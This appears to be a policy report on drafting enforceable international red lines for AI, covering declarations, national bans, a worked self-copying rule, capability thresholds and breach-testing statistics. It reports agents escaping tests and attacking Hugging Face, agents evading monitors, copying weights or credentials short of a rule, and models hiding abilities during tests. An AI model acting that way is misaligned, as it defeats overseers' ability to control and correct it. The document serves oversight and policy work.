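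That promise is the closest the Declaration comes to a red line. It would be relevant to a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped, but it does not forbid anyone from building a system that might evade shutdown. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed the Declaration.

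Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued an earlier appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. It refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards. It says AI "must remain under human guidance, supervision, and control", as quoted in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). It also raises the idea of a UN institution that would bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

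Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders supported the appeal, which is not binding and does not specify thresholds. The United States and China were absent again. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

Governments have come closer to prohibitions in narrower areas. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation that calls for a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the one binding international treaty on AI, but Schwab and colleagues found that it addresses neither loss of control nor AI that helps people make weapons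 of mass destruction.

There is less agreement on other weapons. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 non-binding principles affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. Geo News' *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* (2026) reported that in July, Guterres was still calling for international law to ban "killer robots" and for companies to prove that any AI system open to children is safe.

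He was speaking at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Global Call's organisers had hoped would produce an outcome document defining red lines. Two months later, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for them (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* gives May 2027 as the date of the next Dialogue, which is well after the Call's deadline.

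On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles that require humans always to be in control of AI. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that they came from confidential talks between companies, officials and academics. They are no substitute for an agreement between states.

### Seven domains or six

Negotiators would first have to decide which subjects a treaty should cover. The seventh Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, brought 76 experts from 16 countries to London. Participants judged red lines necessary in seven domains. The Global Call's organisers report that six domains came up at every one of their workshops.

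| Athens Roundtable | Global Call workshops |
|---|---|
| Large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | Two domains: mass manipulation, and children's safety |
| Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | AI that helps people to make such weapons |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | Part of offensive cyber capabilities |
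| Lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| Human rights and justice | No counterpart |

Mass surveillance falls under human rights and justice in the Athens list. The Global Call lists it as an example of a possible red line and cites UNESCO's recommendation, but it doesn't obviously fit any of the six workshop domains. This is probably because the workshops were looking for harms that no government wants, and many governments want surveillance.

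A treaty limited to the six domains would leave out much of the law that already exists. Schwab and colleagues found 12 prohibitions on surveillance in the jurisdictions they studied, and nine of them fit none of the six domains. Eight of those nine come from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample.

The agreement between the workshops is also weaker evidence than it looks. The organisers say the six domains surfaced independently, but the same campaign was behind the whole series. The Athens Roundtable was itself one of the six workshops, and its participants produced a list of seven.

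### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Schwab and colleagues wanted to know whether an international agreement could be built from national rules. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions, including Brazil, Kenya, Japan and the EU. They read the original texts, used AI to help extract the provisions, and asked outside experts to check the findings for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found no rule, they recorded that as a result.

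Of 127 prohibitions identified as relevant to general-purpose AI, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid a harmful outcome, whatever the system's design or its user's intention. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities.

The prohibitions match the international debate poorly, especially on the worst harms. The researchers found only one prohibition on AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capability. They found more prohibitions related to loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those come from the United Arab Emirates.

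The wording of these rules also varies greatly. Emirati ethics documents forbid AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch, while India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions. The EU's Code of Practice obliges developers not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable. No two of these rules share a threshold or trigger, and no prohibition in the sample defines a capability level at which it takes effect.

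Another weakness is that 56% of the prohibitions do not specify who would notice a breach. Of the 39 absolute bans, which most resemble red lines, 27 specify no way of detecting one. Some of these bans can still be useful, because many are criminal laws that rely on complaints and ordinary police work. That approach suits a fake intimate image with an identifiable victim, but it would probably fail for a model that secretly copied itself, since there might be nobody to complain.

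The figures have limits. The researchers excluded the United States and China, and they left out defence and national security, so the sample contains no rules on autonomous weapons. They counted a sentence in an ethics charter the same way as an article of a statute. They also chose the jurisdictions for variety, so the sample is not representative. One of the researchers works at The Future Society, which helps to lead the Global Call, although the finding that national law offers little to build on does not make the campaign's task look easier.

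### Can rivals agree on a minimum?

The main political argument for red lines is that they require so little of states. The Global Call's organisers describe them as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, argued at the launch that if nations cannot agree on what to do with AI, they should at least agree on what it must never do, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025). The campaign points to the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons, which rivals negotiated during the Cold War.

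A July 2026 report from the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, found that governments broadly agree on four risks: AI cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that people cannot control (Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*). All four are among the Global Call's six domains.

But governments find it easier to share a fear than to accept a limit. At the summit in Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to bind themselves while adversaries stay free. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the US and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most, were moving apart.

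Supporters can reply that the largest powers need not join at the start. Middle powers and campaigners produced the 1997 treaty against landmines without several major military states. The landmine treaty is only partly comparable, because most of the leading AI models come from the two absent countries. A coalition would have more influence if it required compliance for access to its markets, as the Dialogues' scientists proposed.

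Competition between companies raises a similar problem, because a customer refused by one company can look for a less strict supplier. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and early in 2026 it refused to drop those limits. The refusal shows that a company can hold a red line at considerable cost. A common rule would also prevent the customer from finding a less strict supplier, at least among the suppliers it covers.

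Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch criticised the September appeal, arguing that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He wants governments to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. His argument is strong for break-ins, which are already illegal, but weaker for self-replication or deceiving overseers, which Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't prohibit. Governments could also enforce existing law while negotiating, and Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps at home before any international agreement.

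### Vague lines and early lines

Critics reasonably call some of the proposed lines vague. An agent that rents an extra server to finish its task has gained resources, but few people would call this seeking power. The article on the OECD's website acknowledges this difficulty and proposes that experts describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

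The article suggests prohibiting actions that give a system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This definition still needs much work, since an agent that installs a better search tool at its user's request might breach it. Such vagueness is a reason to start with red lines that experts can define more easily, such as a ban on unauthorised self-replication, but it is not an argument against red lines in general.

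Proving compliance is a harder problem. The article concludes that developers of current language models "probably" could not prove that their systems would stay within a red line, because they cannot fully explain or predict what the models do. If regulators demanded such proof, the red line could in effect halt new models. The article accepts this and compares AI to nuclear power, where operators must show that a plant is safe enough even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that safe. Companies have a reason to prefer the Seoul wording, which lets them continue with adequate safeguards.

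Drawing red lines too early is also a risk. Rules often rely on a measurable proxy for danger, such as the computing power behind a model. Work listed in the Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* warns that careless drafting or new technology can make the proxy a poor measure of danger, leaving the rule ineffective or even harmful. The mistake would be worse in a treaty because treaties are slow to amend.

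The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* argues that reasonable but imperfect thresholds protect the public better than having no safety standards while waiting for certainty. Delay also carries risk, because governments cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. The Dialogues' scientists also meant their list to grow as the technology changed. A red line against unauthorised copying should stay useful longer than one based on computing power, because it describes the event people want to prevent.

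Early drafting may be useful even if no treaty follows soon. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid global progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments would then have little time to write a good text and would probably use whatever was ready. So far, the incidents of 2026 have prompted declarations but no prohibitions.

### Just short of the line

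A red line may also make everything on the permitted side look acceptable. Suppose a law forbids agents from copying their own model weights to another computer without approval. An agent that copies its credentials and memory there has not crossed the line, though it may have done most of what an attacker would need. Its developer could still advertise that it had never breached a red line. Companies might also train models up to a capability threshold and treat the last measurement below it as permission to release.

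The best reply is to keep other rules for conduct that stops short of a red line. The EU combines outright bans with duties for high-risk systems and advanced models. A regulator could also require companies to report near misses, such as an agent copying its credentials. Supporters generally accept that red lines need such rules, and the article on the OECD's website describes red lines as an incomplete solution.

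This reply works only where the other rules exist. Schwab and colleagues found that Peru and Switzerland had prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, but no provisions aimed at such AI that covered systemic risk assessment, model evaluation or serious incident reporting. In countries like these, an agent that stops just short of prohibited behavior may face no AI-specific rule.

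## Writing a red line that can be tested

The Global Call for AI Red Lines left the wording of its prohibitions to scientists and diplomats. An inspector can't enforce a slogan such as "AI must stay under human control" without knowing what counts as a breach and what would prove one. To turn a slogan into a rule, its drafters have to settle seven parts:

- the forbidden event, described so that two inspectors would agree on whether it happened
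- the systems and people that the rule covers
- the conditions in which it applies, such as internal tests as well as public use
- the evidence that counts
- who bears the burden of proof
- the exceptions, and who may grant them
- the consequence of a breach.

Slogans usually describe only the forbidden event, and only loosely. The conditions under which a rule applies are easy to overlook. A rule limited to products on the market would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. If a rule doesn't specify what must happen after a breach, staff who find one have to decide under pressure whether to stop. OpenAI's staff faced that decision after the alert of 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

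Exceptions can leave a rule with little effect. In November 2026, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an opinion newsletter, objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt. The objection is fair, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. An exception is safer if someone outside the team that benefits has to grant it and record the reason.

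### The burden of proof

The IDAIS statement puts the burden of proving safety on developers and suggests rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs as ways to meet it. Who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is poor, because a lack of evidence favours release if a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, but counts against release if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

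Developers may find this burden harder to meet as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that companies justify releasing a model partly by citing upper limits on its risk. A test can supply such a limit only if the model does badly on it. A model that fails an easy hacking test probably can't carry out a difficult attack, but if it passes every available test, developers can't use those tests to rule out harder attacks.

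The rule should also name who may see the evidence. The research group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's researchers saw that evidence, but readers have to trust their account of it.

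After an incident, it would be reasonable to require the regulator to show that the forbidden event happened and the company to show that somebody had authorised it, because the company holds the approval records.

### "Never" and "less than one in a thousand"

"The agent never does this" is a claim about every possible run, so a single breach disproves it, but no number of clean test runs can prove it. An agent that breaks a rule once in 10,000 tasks on average still has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of getting through 1,000 independent test tasks without a breach.

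Sampling can support only the weaker claim that the agent breaks the rule with probability below p per task, and only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. The choice of p also has to account for how many tasks the agent performs. At a rate of one in a million, an agent that performs two million tasks a day would break the rule twice a day on average.

Only a proof or a physical limit can support a claim that an AI system will never do something. Nobody can yet prove what a large language model will do in every situation, but engineers can sometimes prove things about the software around it. For example, if a payment program contains no way to send more than £500, that limit holds whatever the model does, provided the agent can't change the program. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes earlier work that recommends deterministic guarantees for events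 that are unacceptable in any circumstances and probability estimates for other risks.

A red line can treat every actual breach as a violation, while the test before release requires evidence that the breach rate is below p. The law similarly forbids all theft, although nobody expects the number of thefts to be zero.

### A rule against self-copying

The rule "No AI system may copy itself without authorisation" leaves most of the seven parts unspecified. The invented wording below shows how drafters might complete it.

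| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Forbidden event | An agent's action causes its model weights, or a new model of similar or greater ability, to be stored or run anywhere that no authorisation covers |
| Systems and people | Every agent that can run commands; the company that runs the agent is responsible |
| Conditions | Training, internal tests and public use |
| Evidence | Storage, network and billing records that the agent can't change |
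| Burden of proof | Before release, on the company; after an incident, the regulator proves the copy and the company proves the authorisation |
| Exceptions | Tests that provoke copying inside a sealed environment, if the regulator has approved them |
| Consequence | The company stops the agent, finds and deletes the copies, and reports within 24 hours; the regulator decides when the agent may restart |

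Copying here includes making a new model of similar ability, as it does in the scientists' statement, because otherwise an agent could avoid the rule by training one. Authorisation means that a named employee has approved the copy beforehand, in a record the agent can't edit, and has stated where it may go, how many copies there may be and when the approval expires. Approval from another agent doesn't count, nor does approval the agent obtained by giving a false reason.

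The rule must allow ordinary work. A nightly backup runs on a fixed schedule without any action by the agent, so it doesn't breach the rule. When demand rises, a company starts more copies of a model on its servers. If an agent manages those servers, a standing authorisation could let it run up to 50 copies in two named data centres until the end of the month. A 51st copy or a copy in a third data centre would be a breach.

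Testers could check an agent against this rule by building a sealed imitation of the company's network. It would contain working credentials, "outside" storage that the testers control, and a dummy file in place of the weights. They would run the whole agent, including its usual harness, on tasks that copying would make easier. In some tasks, the agent would learn that its server will shut down before it can finish. In others, a person would refuse its request to make a copy.

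The testers would also need to order one agent to copy itself, to confirm that copying is possible and that the records show it. Without this check, a result of zero might mean only that the records were incomplete. They would also give the agent some authorised copying to do, since an agent that refuses all copying would be of little use for managing servers.

The agent would pass if it made no unauthorised copies of itself, and no blocked attempts to do so, over the agreed number of runs with both checks working. Blocked attempts count as failures because the control that stopped them may be missing elsewhere. After about 3,000 clean runs, testers could be 95% confident that the agent tries to copy itself in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of this kind.

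Two cases would still cause arguments. Many agents use a model through a provider's online service and can't access its weights. Suppose one of these agents rents a server, installs its own harness, memory and credentials there, and keeps using the same online model. The wording doesn't cover this because no weights have moved, yet a second agent is now running that nobody approved. The drafters could add "or a second running instance of the agent" to the forbidden event. Companies would then need a standing authorisation for agents that start helper agents for parts of a task, but this would be a small burden.

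The other case comes from a simulation in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A user asked an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 to follow a written plan and prepare everything needed to train a model further. The agent copied the model's weights to a new folder on the same computer and selected harmful training data. If the weights had been the agent's own, one inspector might call the copy a breach, while another might say that the request covered it, because engineers often duplicate a model before changing it. An authorisation that named the permitted folders would settle whether the copy was allowed. However, selecting harmful data was more dangerous than making the copy, and a rule about copying doesn't cover it.

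### The specification problem

Self-improvement is much harder to define than copying. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews that asked researchers about red lines for AI that does AI research. Of the 182 people invited, 25 were interviewed in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response if crossed, which is closer to a capability threshold than to a prohibition.

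Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They were divided over whether red lines were a good response, and even supporters saw difficulties. One, who works on forecasting, described what the paper calls the specification problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it.

For example, participants proposed milestones such as an AI that writes 10,000 lines of correct code, one that completes 40-hour tasks, and one that trains a seven-billion-parameter model by itself. An inspector could measure any of these. But a company could reach all three without runaway self-improvement, which might instead come from a different technique that reaches none of them. "AI must not improve itself without people" describes the fear better, but it might also cover ordinary software that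 makes programs run faster.

The copying rule has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If "similar ability" means scoring within 10% of the original on an agreed test, the rule allows an agent to train a copy that scores 11% lower. Drafters can reduce the problem by keeping the broad wording in the rule and using the exact figure as a presumption, which either side may challenge with other evidence. Companies would then be less certain whether they comply.

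Participants also worried about verification, which one called "a nightmare", and about timing, since a line drawn too early blocks useful work and one drawn too late is useless. A former researcher at a leading company described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a reasonable argument for using red lines where trust matters more than flexibility.

According to the paper, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Only five clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, so the interviews don't show that researchers reject red lines. Transparency also supports red lines, because reports would supply evidence that an inspector needs. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally.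 A rule that applied only at public release would not cover those models.

The sample was small and not random. Ten participants came through recommendations or professional contacts, one author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and an AI model sorted participants into camps. The interviews are also more than a year old, a long time for opinions about AI research. They are better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many hold each view.

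### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies face the specification problem when they write the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers name the capabilities in advance and link the test results to decisions about development and release. In one kind of test, novices try to complete a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates.

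The thresholds are usually vague. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in creating biological weapons, a threshold that identifies the right danger but gives no number a regulator could enforce consistently. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 16% with it. One company could call this difference meaningful and another call it small, and both would be following their frameworks. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, noted in a 2025 call for research proposals that commitments based on such thresholds also rely on accurate tests, so a precise threshold doesn't help if the measurement is wrong.

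A capability also differs from a risk. An attack usually takes several steps, and the harm depends on who tries it and how well the target defends itself. If an attacker has a 20% chance of success at each of four independent steps, the whole attack succeeds 0.16% of the time. A model that doubles the chance at every step raises this to 2.6%, sixteen times as high, while one that doubles it at a single step raises the total only to 0.32%. The same improvement on a test could therefore mean very different increases in danger.

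Some methods that Jackson and colleagues review would instead set thresholds on the estimated probability or cost of harm. These thresholds would relate more directly to what people fear. But many of the inputs would be experts' guesses, and most current methods assume that the inputs are independent, which the paper says is rarely justified. A figure like "2.6% a year" could make regulators more confident than the evidence warrants.

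### Red lines on a model's values

A rule could restrict the priorities that lead to forbidden outputs instead of listing the outputs one by one. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026) proposes red lines on how a model ranks values, types of evidence and sources of information. Each test question describes a situation and makes the model choose between two options, such as security and independence. A value's win rate is the fraction of times the model chose it when it was an option. If security was an option 1,000 times and the model chose it 966 times, security's win rate is 0.966.

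Lee defines 27 warning signals. One appears if power ranks among a model's top five values out of ten, and another if security wins at least 95% of the time. The more serious classification requires both an unusual ranking and a large gap in win rates. This approach is attractive because one signal might cover thousands of situations in medicine, law and education without anyone having to list them beforehand.

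Lee put about 397,000 such choices to seven models. GPT-5 nano stood out, with eight signals and a win rate of 0.966 for security. The ranking also depended on the setting, since six of the seven models ranked security first in questions about defence. A model that looks balanced on average can therefore have very different priorities in one profession.

These results do not yet support a red line. Lee derived the thresholds from the same seven models, so it is unsurprising that one stands out. All seven ranked power ninth or tenth, so none triggered the most alarming signal, and nobody knows how a model that did would behave. The signal for a single dominant value also appeared in Claude Haiku, but there it came from concern for everyone's welfare.

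The most important gap is between a model's answers and its actions. Lee acknowledges that the link between a model's ranking and its ordinary behaviour still needs validation. An agent might choose security over power in a questionnaire and still take administrator rights when they would help it finish a task. For now, an unusual ranking is a good reason to test a model further, but not to ban it.

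### Motive, capability and evasion

Huang and colleagues start from theories of crime that attribute harmful conduct to a combination of motive, ability and weak control. They divide loss of control into three factors: misaligned motive, such as a model's tendency to protect itself or seek power; the capability to do serious harm; and the ability to evade monitoring. They measured 13 aspects of these factors with 29 tasks and multiplied the three factor scores together. A model that scored 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would get a total of about 0.11. If its motive score fell to 0.1, the total would drop to about 0.03, even though the model was just as capable.

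To test whether the total score predicts failure, the researchers ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure only if the agent achieved a harmful goal and a monitoring model missed it when reading the record afterwards. Models with higher total scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared individual models in individual scenarios. Capability alone did not explain the differences, since Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than the similarly capable GPT-5.2.

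The correlation of 0.84 comes from only 13 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. The researchers also built each scenario from the same aspects that make up the score, which makes some agreement likely. In at least one case, the agent's instructions told it to hide attack code, so its failure may reflect obedience to those instructions more than a motive of its own. Nobody has compared the scores with real incidents.

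Multiplying the scores would also create a loophole in a rule, because a model that hides its abilities during tests may get a lower capability score and therefore a lower total. In addition, a total of 0.12 does not correspond to any event that an inspector could look for.

The framework seems more useful for deciding what to fix. Training Qwen3.5-27B against its weakest aspects of motive cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%, with little loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which tricks to expect from that model brought the rate down to 22%. A regulator could use the three factors similarly, for example by requiring stronger monitoring for a capable model that is good at evading it.

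### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a threshold that looks far more exact. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens:

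perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average of −ln pᵢ is 1.04, which is called the log-perplexity or loss. The perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

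OpenAI measures loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. On the company's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. This uncertainty is his best argument for the measure, because nobody can test for a particular skill without first thinking of it.

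Under his proposal, developers would commit not to pass a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone could be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and wrote that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the models.

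OpenAI's proposal still lacks several parts of a testable rule. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman left enforcement and the role of governments open. It adds that outsiders can't verify the published figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

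Comparing companies would be difficult too. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. A limit of 0.9 would stop the first model and allow the second. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had used in training.

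Models might also reach the limit quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older pace but about five months at the recent one, which is very little time to invent a new way of monitoring models. Some of the acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested.

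### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model improves by trial and reward. The figures below compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. They come from his reply, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

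| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. This is an example of the specification problem, because the measure is precise to three decimal places but ranks the models in the wrong order.

Kaplan also argued that companies could get around the limit at almost no cost by changing the training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Third, he objected that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

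The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from reasoning and wanted other measurements alongside it. Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also favours having outside auditors work inside AI companies, and a delay before companies use a new model to build its successor.

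His measures track the danger more directly, but most are available only once a model is largely trained. A company can measure loss during pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent. A sensible rule could use loss as an early trigger for closer inspection and base the decision to continue on tests of the finished model. It would also need an outside party to run the measurements, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete and each would benefit from a limit that restricted the other first.

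The older alternative, a threshold based on computing power, is becoming less reliable. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. California's SB 53 uses that figure as its threshold. McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident unregulated. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. If algorithms keep improving, regulators will have to lower that figure too.

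## Testing for rare breaches before release

Before a company releases an agent, it can run the agent on test tasks and count how often the agent crosses a red line. A count of zero is evidence that breaches are rare, and a larger test with no breaches supports a lower estimate of the breach rate. This reasoning works well for products that behave the same way inside and outside the laboratory, but less well for AI agents, partly because many of them can tell when they are being tested.

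### The rule of three

Suppose an agent breaches a red line with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

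When the upper bound p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So if n runs produce no breach, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Breaches at that rate, with a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 every ten days |

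A developer with 300,000 clean runs can't rule out nearly ten breaches a day in a service of that size, though the true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

A pass mark of zero breaches also fails many good agents. An agent that breaches once in 300,000 runs on average does so a third as often as the 1-in-100,000 standard allows, yet it has only a 37% chance of getting through 300,000 runs without a breach. Its developer will be tempted to try again. But an agent that only just misses the standard has a 5% chance of passing a single test and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. A regulator should therefore require developers to register tests in advance and report every attempt.

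Large tests also take time. If each run lasts ten hours, 300,000 runs take three million hours in total, which is about four months with 1,000 agents working at once.

Developers of self-driving cars faced the same problem a decade ago. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. At the US rate for human drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance was about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about 12.5 years. AI developers can run many more tests in parallel, but they test most agents in made-up situations rather than in real conditions like the traffic a car meets on a public road.

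### Repeating the same scenarios

Testers are unlikely to write 300,000 different scenarios. They might instead write 300 and run each one 1,000 times. Runs of the same scenario tend to end alike because they share whatever tempts or deters the agent. The correlation within scenarios, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always end the same way. To find how many independent runs the test is worth, testers divide the total by the design effect, where m is the number of runs per scenario:

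design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 1,000 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1, or 100.9. The 300,000 runs therefore give about as much information as 3,000 independent ones. This raises the upper bound on the breach rate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

More repetition barely helps, because at this correlation 300 scenarios can never provide more information than 3,000 independent runs (300 ÷ 0.1), however often testers repeat them. Adding new scenarios helps much more. With ten runs of each, testers would need about 57,000 scenarios to match 300,000 independent runs.

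The formula is only approximate for such rare events, and testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no breaches. They have to assume a value or take one from an earlier agent that did breach the rule. In the worst case, each scenario either always or never triggers a breach, so the 300,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 300 independent runs.

Published tests are much smaller. Huang and colleagues used 400 simulated cases, drawn from 20 scenarios, each with 20 cases that differ only in surface details. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.1, the 400 cases would be worth about 138 independent runs for each model. This is enough to compare models that fail often, but not to show that failures are rare.

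### The UK evaluation of July 2026

A failure rate can't be interpreted without a lot of context, as the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 evaluation shows. The Institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

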